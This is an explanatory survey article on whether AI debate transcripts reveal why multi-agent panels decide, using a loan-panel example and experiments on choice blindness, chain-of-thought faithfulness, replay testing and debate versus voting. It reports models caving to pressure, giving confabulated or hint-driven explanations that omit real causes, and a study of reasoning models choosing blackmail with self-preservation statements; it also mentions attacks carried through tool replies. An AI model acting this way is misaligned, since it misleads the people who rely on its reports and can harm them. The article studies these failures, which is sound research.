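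Wu connects these results to the quality of training data. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models, which score responses in place of human judges, on data in which some of the preferences had been reversed. Reversing about 16 per cent of them halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses for the smaller model. Halving it for the larger model took about 33 per cent. With 10 per cent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy, the usual measure, fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers who rely on accuracy could miss the problem. The annotation experiment shows how little annotators checked their choices after recording them. Because they had chosen before the swap, it does not show that anything like 91 per cent of real preferences are wrong. Nor does it show how often annotators would make the same choice twice.

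### Telling a model that it chose the other response

A language model has no card to switch, so Wu misstated the model's choice instead. Each of fifteen models compared two responses and gave reasons. Wu then calmly remarked that the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. The model's first message stayed in the conversation. Wu counted how often each model went along with the false statement over 200 pairs.

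In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 accepted the false statement about which response it had preferred once in 100 attempts. In that case, it had first called Response A unhelpful and repetitive and preferred B for steering the discussion towards a solution. After being told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused and clear and that B introduced a confusing tangent. The second explanation is as fluent as the first, and a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to doubt it.

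Most of the models rarely made this mistake. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six did so in between 4.1 and 33 per cent. The models did much better than the human annotators, but their task was also much easier because the text of the conversation included their earlier choices, while the annotators had no record to consult. A fairer comparison would have let the annotators look back at what they chose.

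To make the models' task harder, Wu ran a version in which the first message contained the choice but no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. But six models stayed close to zero, and acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen and fell in one. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%", which presents the most striking case as if it were the general result.

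Wu also says in the abstract that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring, but the experiment cannot really separate the two. Even in the harder version, the label was still there to read, so a model that corrected the mistake may have read its own label, or it may have compared the responses again and reached the same preference. It could do either without remembering how it first decided. The failures are equally ambiguous, since DeepSeek-R1 might have overlooked a one-word answer or treated the user's statement as more authoritative than its own. Wu also removed any private chain of thought the models had produced, which is where a record of the original decision would most likely have been.

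In a third condition, the user described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent among the thirteen models for which Wu ran this condition properly; for the other two, a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement. This failure differs from choice blindness because the model changes its answer under pressure while still keeping track of what it chose. Many models that would not accept a false account of their earlier choice gave up that choice when asked to reconsider. An agent's accurate memory of its first answer is therefore no evidence that it will keep that answer in a debate.

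Wu found that models were more likely to accept the false statement when their preference had been weak, as people are when their moral opinions are weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had disagreed with the human annotators who originally labelled the pair. A model can hold an unpopular preference firmly, so asking it the same question many times would be a better measure. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

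### Models favour answers they take to be their own

In most debates, each agent reads its own previous response before writing the next one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model's final answer. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received a second prompt with the answer and stated accuracy of another, fictitious model, and gave a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

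Averaged over all the kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, changed 32.5 per cent of its answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1 per cent when it could. Seeing the answer also raised the probability it gave to that answer, although a model's own earlier guess is not new evidence about a city's latitude. When Kumaran and colleagues said that the displayed answer came from a different model, the effect vanished, with changes in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was not. So it was not simply that the model preferred whatever answer was on the page. (Debate researchers have used the same trick in reverse, presenting a peer's text as the agent's own.)

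Kumaran and colleagues also ran a test close to a swap. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then displayed the wrong answer as the one it had given. The model changed 74.5 per cent of these planted answers, against 8.8 per cent of its real ones, so it was evidently still processing the question and not just copying the displayed answer. But it kept about a quarter of the planted answers, even though it could answer the question perfectly.

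The same models gave too much weight to disagreement. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence after contrary advice by about 2.6 times as much as a perfectly rational reasoner would have with the same information, while it responded to supporting advice almost correctly. An agent in a debate is subject to both tendencies at once, and which one is stronger may depend on details such as whether the program repeats the agent's earlier answer in the prompt. The agent will usually mention neither tendency in its message, and will write instead that the evidence still supports its position or that its colleague made a good point.

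### Explaining a choice that was never made

In swap studies, participants make a real choice, which the experimenter then misrepresents to them. Shkolnikov (2026) removed the choice altogether in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and answer only "DONE". Later in the game, he asked them which one they had chosen.

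A language model with fixed parameters computes its state entirely from the text so far. In every run of this game, the text was the same up to the point where the model wrote "DONE", so the state was the same too. If one run then yields option 3 and another option 7, the difference must have arisen afterwards. The models' answers did spread over the ten options, so the models had not settled on one in advance. When the instructions named a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, so poor memory does not explain the spread.

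Shkolnikov then picked an answer at random according to the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model kept to that option in about 99 per cent of cases and, when asked why it had chosen it, gave a reason for it. The paper gives no percentage for the explanations, and the automatic scoring checked which option each explanation named, not whether the reason made sense. In a control, the instructions supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), and the models repeated that reason. This shows that they can look up a reason, but no one had made a choice based on it.

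These explanations may still be partly right. If a model's explanation for choosing 7 is that people often think of 7 as random, that might be why 7 was a likely answer. But it can't be why one run produced 7 and another produced 3, because a random draw outside the model made that difference. Debates usually involve the same kind of draw. Suppose that agent A in the loan example would answer "approve" in 55 runs out of 100 and "refuse" in the other 45. Whichever answer it gives in the first round, it will explain that answer in the second round by citing the applicant's income or the collateral, not the draw.

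Anthropic has found some evidence that models can use more than the text when they judge their own past output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically said it had not. Lindsey then repeated the test, but also added the pattern associated with that word to the model's earlier activations. This time the model tended to say it had meant the word. The visible conversation was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations.

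The model's answer depended on what it had been computing before the word appeared, so it was doing more than looking up a label. The result is also a form of choice blindness, since the experimenter could make the model claim a word it had never chosen. Such access to internal states is also unreliable. Wu cites a separate test from the same work in which even the best models noticed an injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

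### From swapped explanations to ordinary ones

Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulated too, and that truthful ones are the exception that needs proof, because people justify choices they never made in the same way as choices they did make. Their data do not establish this. Raters could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart, which shows that confidence and detail are useless as signs of truth, but people may still have had true information about their choices when nobody had tampered with the cards. Similarly, someone could describe a holiday they took and one they did not take with equal fluency, and still be remembering the real one.

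The swaps prove that a person or a model can produce a convincing explanation for a choice they did not make. One clear case is enough to prove this, and there are many. But a detection rate cannot show how often ordinary explanations arise in the same way. The annotators who missed the swap but described the response they had actually chosen are counted as failing to detect it, although their explanations may have been true. A model that always remembers its answer could detect every swap and may still be unable to identify what led to that answer.

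These studies suggest a way to test statements in a transcript where an agent explains its own earlier decision. Suppose A writes in the second round, "I approved because the income is stable." A researcher could replay that round after changing A's first message to a bare "refuse". If A now explains just as readily that it refused because the collateral is weak, a reader learns little from its account about its first decision beyond the word already in the log. If A objects that it would not have refused, the account may contain more, though A might only have assessed the application afresh.

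## How can one test whether a transcript drove the decision?

Researchers can replay a debate with one message changed to test an agent's account of its own first answer. They can also use this method to find out whether the message influenced the other agents, and which part of it did.

### From the case to the verdict

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. For the loan panel, arrows run from the application file and each agent's instructions to that agent's first answer, and from that answer to the agent's first message. The messages affect the revised answers in the second round, and the aggregation rule turns those answers into the verdict. Random draws also affect any text a model writes.

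Another arrow runs directly from the file to each revised answer, because every agent sees the file again in the second round. Agent A can therefore reach "refuse" through B's message or by rereading the file, and the log doesn't show which. If the collateral is weak, that alone could lead both agents to mention it.

An intervention cuts the link between the file and B's message. The researcher returns the debate to the end of the first round, puts a chosen text in place of B's message and lets the agents continue. The effect of the original message m, compared with a replacement m′, is the difference it makes to the probability of a given verdict:

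effect = P(refuse | do(message = m)) − P(refuse | do(message = m′))

The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the researcher set the message instead of letting B write it. Because the models' output varies from run to run, estimating each probability takes many replays.

The researcher must also decide whose copy of the message to edit. In a protocol like that of Batra and colleagues, B rereads its own message before it answers again. If the researcher edits B's copy too, the verdict may change because B changed its own answer. A test of B's influence on the other agents should therefore edit only their copies.

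### What each edit isolates

Different replacements separate different parts of a message's influence.

| Edit | What a comparison with the original isolates |
|---|---|
| Delete B's message | Everything the message contributed, including its mere presence |
| Replace it with neutral filler of equal length | Its content, apart from the effect of having more text to read |
| Keep the answer, remove the argument | What the argument adds to the bare answer |
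| Keep the argument, remove the answer | What the stated answer adds to the argument |
| Substitute a contradicting argument | Whether readers follow what the argument says |
| Early readout of A's new answer | Whether A's own written reasons could have changed its answer |
| Change the author label | The influence of the apparent source |
| Replace A's activations | Which internal information carried the influence |

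Deleting a message leaves a gap where the other agents may expect a reply. Replacing the message with filler controls for this. In tests of single models, the usual filler is a row of dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces a model's entire written reasoning with a single "...", citing evidence that measurements are more reliable when the filler doesn't repeat. In a debate, a few sentences about something irrelevant, such as the lender's opening hours, would probably look more natural than dots.

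When A seems to respond to any objection, one can test this by replacing B's argument with one that contradicts it. If A switches to "refuse" whether B writes that the collateral is weak or that it is ample, the content of the argument does not cause the switch.

One test is to change a message's author label while keeping its wording the same. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the same wrong claim appeared either as a model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. An agent may therefore dispute a mistake in another agent's message but let the same mistake stand in its own earlier message.

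Researchers can use early readout and replaced activations to examine a single agent's turn. Early readout would take place after A has read B's message but before A writes any reasons. To replace activations, the researcher copies them from a run where A reads one version of B's message into a run where A reads another. If A's answer changes to match the run the activations came from, those activations carried the influence of B's message.

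### The loan panel in numbers

Suppose the lender replays the second round 100 times with each version of B's message (the figures are invented). With the original message, the panel refuses the loan in 90 replays. It refuses in 40 when B's message is missing, in 40 when filler replaces it, and in 85 when B writes only "refuse".

The full message raises the refusal rate by 50 points. Replacing it with filler has the same result as deleting it, so the presence of extra text alone makes no difference. The word "refuse" alone accounts for 45 of those points, and the argument adds only 5. In the log, A and C write that the collateral argument persuaded them, so a reader who trusts the log will credit the wrong part of the message. An applicant who responds by having the collateral revalued would be disputing a point that hardly affected the outcome.

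These figures only partly settle what happened in any one run. They put the chance that B's message was necessary for any given refusal between 56 and 67 per cent. If the message never turns a refusal into an approval, 40 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway and the message made the difference in the other 50, or 56 per cent. But the message might turn a refusal into an approval in up to 10 runs, since only 10 end in approval when it is present. If it did so in all 10, only 30 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and the share rises to 67 per cent.

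### Messages that inform but have no effect

Researchers encountered this problem before agents could write prose. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games. In each round, the agents saw the payoffs, exchanged symbols and then chose their actions. When the payoffs changed every round, each agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, which looked like communication.

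The researchers then changed the symbols that agents received. This had practically no effect on what the receiver did in 89.3 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest. When they trained agents that received only random symbols, the link between an agent's own symbols and its actions was just as strong as before. The link was a by-product of the networks' design, which computed the symbol and the action from shared layers. It almost disappeared when separate networks produced the two. The receivers had little use for the symbols because they could already tell from the payoffs what the other player was likely to do.

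Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for messages that carry information about what the sender sees or does, and "positive listening" for messages that change what the receiver does. A transcript is direct evidence only of signalling. B's paragraph on the collateral predicts B's vote very well, but this does not mean that A or C used it.

### Testing the reasoning of single models

Work on language models began with the written reasoning of single models, which Turpin and colleagues tested in 2023 by changing the input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their reasoning justified the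 chosen option and never mentioned the pattern. The experiment shows that an explanation can omit a cause of the answer, but not whether the reasoning itself had any effect.

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, edited the reasoning itself. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For early readout, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

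They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent and then chose 4.67 per cent from the options. In this case the written steps clearly affected the answer.

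Two other edits tested whether written reasoning helps for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with dots, which still gives the model extra computing time before it answers, brought no gain in accuracy. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that the wording doesn't contain information hidden from human readers.

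Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than it changed those of the largest model. In separate tests on addition, models also relied on their reasoning less as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer confidently without it. If the same is true of panels, the transcripts of easy cases are the least likely to contain the cause of the verdict.

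Many researchers still rely on written reasoning without testing it. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. It classified 21.7 per cent as containing a method or safety argument that depends on the reasoning accurately describing what the model did.

### Inverted steps, planted arguments and edited checklists

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o by inverting the first step of its reasoning and letting it continue. Another model then scored how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92 per cent of general-knowledge cases and 96 per cent of scientific ones, but in only 20 per cent of mathematical ones. In one case, the inverted step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer was nearly identical to the original.

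Khanzadeh calls this "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that latent knowledge, not the reasoning, drives such answers. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Khanzadeh also observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in later steps. Such an agent may still depend on its later reasoning, even if it does not depend on the first step. The figures are also unreliable. The paper describes 500 queries, but the results come from 30 reasoning traces. If each trace counts once, the rates of 92 and 96 per cent would require at least 35 traces in total.

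Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a much larger test. They had a model write a flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, which ranged from programming to legal decisions. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to give an answer that agreed with its reasoning, or openly explain why it had changed its position. The planted argument also had to change either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

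The twelve open models tested failed in 49.7 per cent of cases, mostly because their output was inconsistent and less often because the planted argument had no influence. Some models dropped the planted argument without comment as soon as they took over. Others reasoned to one conclusion and then gave a different answer. Scores ranged from 26 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73 per cent for Qwen3-32B. They averaged 24 per cent on programming and 70 per cent on legal decisions. In two model families, reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers lowered the scores, from 60 to 46 per cent in one and from 61 to 51 per cent in the other.

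Under this definition, a model that spots the planted flaw, says so and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Yet an agent that did this in a debate would leave an accurate record. A planted thought also differs from a message from a peer. Han and colleagues could not edit the reasoning of closed models directly, so they put the argument into the conversation, where the models often took it for the user's. In a debate, B's argument always reaches A from outside, so A may be more suspicious of it than the tested models were of what looked like their own thoughts.

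*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines how the answer should change after an edit. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the weights of the true statements determine the grade. If the researchers flip one of these marks, they know what the new grade should be. The lender's rule works the same way. If the income is stable, changing "collateral sufficient" from no to yes should turn a refusal into an approval.

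The twelve models often gave verdicts that matched their own checklists, but they followed edited checklists less reliably. Somov and colleagues compared the share of cases in which the verdict matched the original checklist with the share in which the model also followed the edited one. On three of the four benchmarks, the second share was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. The gap was largest when Qwen3-235B predicted the output of short programs. Its answer matched its own step-by-step trace 74 per cent of the time, but it matched both the original and the edited trace only 16 per cent of the time. The model had probably computed the output from the program, which was still in the prompt. This corresponds to the arrow from the case straight to the answer in the causal graph.

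The models were generally more likely to follow an edit that made a correct checklist wrong than one that corrected a wrong checklist. So although a model that ignores a false entry may be protecting a correct answer, this can't fully explain why models ignore edits. Telling the models that the checklist might have been edited, and that they should give the checklist priority, helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. When the models passed the checklist to a software tool that applied the rule for them, the gap nearly disappeared.

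### How replays can mislead

An edit may have no effect simply because it looks out of place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied reasoning models in a scenario where they could use blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had effects close to zero. When the researchers had the same model regenerate the sentence until it expressed the intended idea, the effects were much larger, and for some ideas the blackmail stopped entirely. A handwritten replacement for B's message could fail in the same way, so it would be better to have B produce the alternatives.

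Unnatural edits can also exaggerate an effect. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so blanking out a channel may disrupt the agents even if the messages contained nothing useful.

Sampling noise matters most for small differences. With 100 replays of each version, the gap between 90 and 40 refusals has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The gap between 90 and 85 has a standard error of nearly 5, so the argument might add nothing or as much as 14 points. To have a good chance of distinguishing a five-point effect from zero, the lender would need about 700 replays of each version. Han and colleagues and Somov and colleagues avoided this noise by switching off random sampling, but each of their comparisons then reflects only one of the continuations the model might produce in normal use.

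Even an unedited replay may differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. This happened because the saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The test didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour. Exact replay may be impossible with models that a company hosts. The lender should therefore compare edited replays with fresh unedited ones rather than with the single original run.

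If either of two causes is enough to produce a decision, each can also hide the other's effect. Suppose that B's argument without the word "refuse" also leads to 85 refusals. The argument then adds 5 points to the bare answer but 45 points to an empty message, and a reader who credits it would be mostly right. If the argument alone leads to only 45 refusals, the earlier conclusion stands. Testing the bare answer gives the same result in both cases, so the lender needs to test the argument alone too.

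One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts can be combined. If either part alone leads to 85 refusals, the argument and the answer get 25 points each. If the argument alone leads to 45 and the answer alone still leads to 85, the argument gets 5 points and the answer gets 45. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this method for steps in an agent's run that interact. Backup routes also exist within a single model. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answers 12, possibly because it has memorised the fact.

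Agents may also restore a point that the researcher has deleted. If the researcher deletes B's paragraph but C brings up the collateral in the second round, the refusal rate may still be 90 when the panel votes after the third. B's paragraph was then unnecessary, but the collateral may still have been decisive. Macar and colleagues handled this by regenerating a model's reasoning until a deleted idea stayed out of it. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all types of statement seemed about equally important.

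Finally, a text can influence a decision and still misdescribe it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they found one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied this reasoning, a sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning.

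The reasoning drove the answer, but a hint that was not in it had shaped which facts the model recalled and how often it reconsidered. (The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.) Replays might likewise show that B's paragraph on the collateral had a large effect without revealing that B was told to act as a skeptic.

### Reading the log for the responsible step

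Replays are expensive, so developers whose agents fail at a task usually look for the mistake by reading the log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can do this, using a benchmark called Who&When with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The researchers define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. But three experts labelled these errors by reading the logs, without correcting the mistakes and running the systems again. They spent about 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels at first.

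The best methods agreed with the experts on the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and on the exact step in 14.2 per cent. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it found the exact step less often than random guessing would on the larger part of the benchmark. The experts also produced their labels by reading the logs, so even perfect agreement would only have shown that models read logs as experts do.

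Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. In one set of simulated attacks on AI agents, replies from online services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks. But 84.6 per cent of the test cases that could be classified used that route, so the high share doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to it. After adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear evidence that these replies were more dangerous than local files.

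Later work on failures relies more on replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe DoVer, a system that edits an agent's plan or message at a saved point and then resumes the run. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, has 12,326 labels. The cause behind each label is known because, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains, the benchmark's creators replay the beginning of a successful run and then introduce an error. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests repairs by running the task again where possible. For web browsing, it instead has a language model judge the edited log, which brings back the problem that replay was meant to solve.

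*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to score diagnoses of failed agent runs. A model reads the log of a failed run in a simulated back office of an online shop, then picks one step and a replacement action. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Without this control, a diagnosis would get credit for successes that a second attempt would have produced anyway.

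Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step is correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing benchmarks, but little better than chance on failures where a replay can confirm the decisive step. In Canale and Soulis's own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

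Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the original cause. Giving the loan panel a reliable valuation just before the vote might correct the verdict, even if the mistake began with B's first message. To find out what effect that message had, the lender would have to change the message itself.

Logs can still help researchers decide what to test. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were more useful for patterns across many failures than for single cases. In the one hand-designed system, all three methods and the experts identified the same agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. A lender with thousands of transcripts could look for the agent whose objections most often come before a change of verdict, and focus its replays on that agent's messages.

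## Does the discussion change the outcome at all?

If the agents gave their first answers before reading one another's, the lender can learn something from its logs without replaying them. It can apply the aggregation rule to those first answers and compare the result with the final verdict. If they match, the discussion didn't decide between approval and refusal, because a vote beforehand would have produced the same verdict. The discussion may still have turned a two-to-one split into unanimity, which matters if the rule requires consensus. If they differ, something in the later rounds changed the verdict, though it may have been a second look at the file rather than the messages.

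### First ballots and jury verdicts

Researchers have long asked the same question about juries. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors to reconstruct the first ballots of 225 criminal juries in Chicago and Brooklyn. In 69 juries the first ballot was unanimous, and the verdict matched it. In another 105, seven to eleven of the twelve jurors first voted guilty; 86 per cent of these juries convicted, 5 per cent acquitted and 9 per cent could not agree. In another 41, one to five jurors first voted guilty, and 91 per cent of these juries acquitted. When the first ballot was split unevenly, the minority side won the verdict in only about 4 per cent of juries.

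Kalven and Zeisel likened deliberation to developing a photograph, which brings out a picture already on the film. A later review by Dennis Devine and colleagues (2001) estimated that about 90 per cent of juries return the verdict their first majority favoured. Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay (1995) found a similarly strong link between first ballot and verdict among juries in Kentucky, but also found that jurors usually discussed the case before that ballot. The ballot may therefore already reflect the discussion. AI agents can all answer before any of them has read a message, so comparing their first answers with the final decision is a cleaner test of the discussion's effect.

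### A model of debate without progress

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The probability that the agent will give a particular answer is that answer's count divided by the total of all its counts. When the agent reads a round of answers, it adds one to the matching count for each answer it reads.

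Suppose an agent has a count of 2 for the correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 2/3. It then reads three answers from agents whose average belief in the correct answer is also 2/3, so it can expect two correct answers and one wrong one. Those answers would bring its counts to 4 and 2, leaving its belief at 2/3.

More generally, let p be the agent's belief in the correct answer, S its total count, n the number of answers it reads and q the average belief of the agents that wrote them. Its count for the correct answer is Sp, and it expects to add nq to that, so

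expected new belief = (Sp + nq) / (S + n)

If q equals p, this is p, so the belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Better-informed peers would help. In the example, the expected belief rises to 0.78 if q is 0.9 but falls to 0.5 if q is 1/3. When agents differ but all read one another and have equal total counts, the weaker agents' expected gains equal the stronger agents' expected losses, so the group's average is expected to stay the same.

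A belief that follows a martingale can still change a great deal. In the example, all three answers are correct with probability 8/27, which raises the belief to 5/6, and all three are wrong with probability 1/27, which lowers it to 1/3. The belief stays at 2/3 only 44 per cent of the time. Debate in this model therefore often changes an agent's belief but does not, on average, move it towards the truth. An experiment in which debate leaves accuracy unchanged may likewise contain many changed verdicts, with the improvements and mistakes cancelling out.

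The model also implies that voting after a discussion can be slightly less accurate than voting before it. Three agents with a belief of 2/3 that vote at once are right 74.1 per cent of the time. If they first read the same three answers and update their counts, the figure drops to 72.4 per cent. Their average belief hasn't changed, but they have all learned from the same lucky or unlucky sample, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

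The theorem is limited as evidence about transcripts because it treats every message as one vote, however good or bad the argument in it. It describes what would happen if arguments had no effect, but only experiments can show whether that is true of real debates.

### Debate against an immediate vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with an immediate majority vote on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 per cent, the vote 76.9 per cent, and the best of nine debate arrangements 73.8 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent. Debating for three or five rounds was generally no better than for two. Arrangements in which a central agent combined the others' answers did worse on average than one agent working alone.

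Debate beat the vote on some benchmarks, usually by a few points. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods differed by no more than about 1.5 points on any of four benchmarks.

Part of the earlier enthusiasm for debate may have come from errors in extracting the agents' answers. Choi and colleagues found that debate beat the vote on school mathematics problems, 75.3 to 67.0 per cent, when they extracted final answers with the method Du and colleagues had used. The vote beat debate, 94.0 to 88.7 per cent, when they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format.

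The arithmetic results show that the outcome can change over the course of a discussion. Qwen's immediate vote was right on 99 of 100 sums, but after two rounds of debate the panel was right on only 76. The later rounds must have replaced about 23 correct verdicts with wrong ones. The experiment had no reflection control, in which agents reconsider without seeing one another's messages, so it can't show whether the messages or the invitation to revise caused the drop.

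Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. It was flat on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 per cent over five rounds. The published figures also seem to begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic, they stay between 49 and 54 per cent, whereas single agents scored 81 per cent, so most of the drop in accuracy apparently happened before the published figures begin.

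They then tried to improve debate by limiting when agents could change their answers. If an agent that had once given the correct answer was never allowed to change it, average accuracy rose above 82 per cent. Nobody could use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing the correct answer. A usable version, in which an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the previous round's majority, averaged about 76 per cent, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote taken before any discussion.

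### When debate beats a vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion from a different model. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares that model with the martingale result. In Hu's model, each answer reflects an underlying concept, roughly a way of understanding the question, and agents use one another's answers to infer which concept is right. If at least one first answer fits the true concept better than any rival concept, later rounds can amplify that answer. Under some further conditions, debate then beats the first vote.

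According to one of the theorems, the next round will be more accurate if the current answers include such a response than if they don't. This compares two starting points, so it doesn't by itself prove that the agents improve on their first answers. The claim that debate beats voting depends on the further conditions.

Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories describe different situations. They say debate neither helps nor hurts when similar agents exchange answers freely, but helps when one of them has something better to contribute. In their system, a leader agent therefore answers alone and consults others only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest it was unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, this scored 87.2 per cent, against 86.4 for a vote among seven answers and 74.8 for ordinary debate. The system beat the vote by only four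 problems, but used about a fifth as many tokens. When the leader is confident there is no discussion, so there is no transcript that a reader could mistake for the cause of the answer.

Agents can also break the martingale by sharing their confidence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others give more weight to confident answers. If agents tend to be more confident when they are correct, expected belief in the correct answer rises. In the earlier example, if each correct answer is confident enough to count twice, the agent's expected belief rises from 0.67 to 0.74 in one round.

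Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence stated by others. On formal logic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.7 per cent with this method, compared with 54.8 for the vote. It reached 61.9 per cent when the researchers also chose the five opening answers from a pool of ten to make them as varied as possible. But a version with varied opening answers that was trained only to pick the right answer scored 60.3, so most of the gain on this test may have come from that training and the wider choice of answers.

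*When Debate Helps* splits the difference between debate and voting into gains and losses. A vote can fail even though one agent has the correct answer, and the paper calls the share of such questions "recoverable headroom". Debate gains when it recovers one of these answers or reaches a correct answer that no agent had at first, and it loses when it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the first vote is right on 70, and a minority of agents has the correct answer on another 12. If debate corrects 6 of those 12, finds 1 correct answer that no agent had, and makes 3 of the 70 wrong, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. The discussion has changed at least 10 verdicts, so judging by the net gain alone would underestimate how often it mattered.

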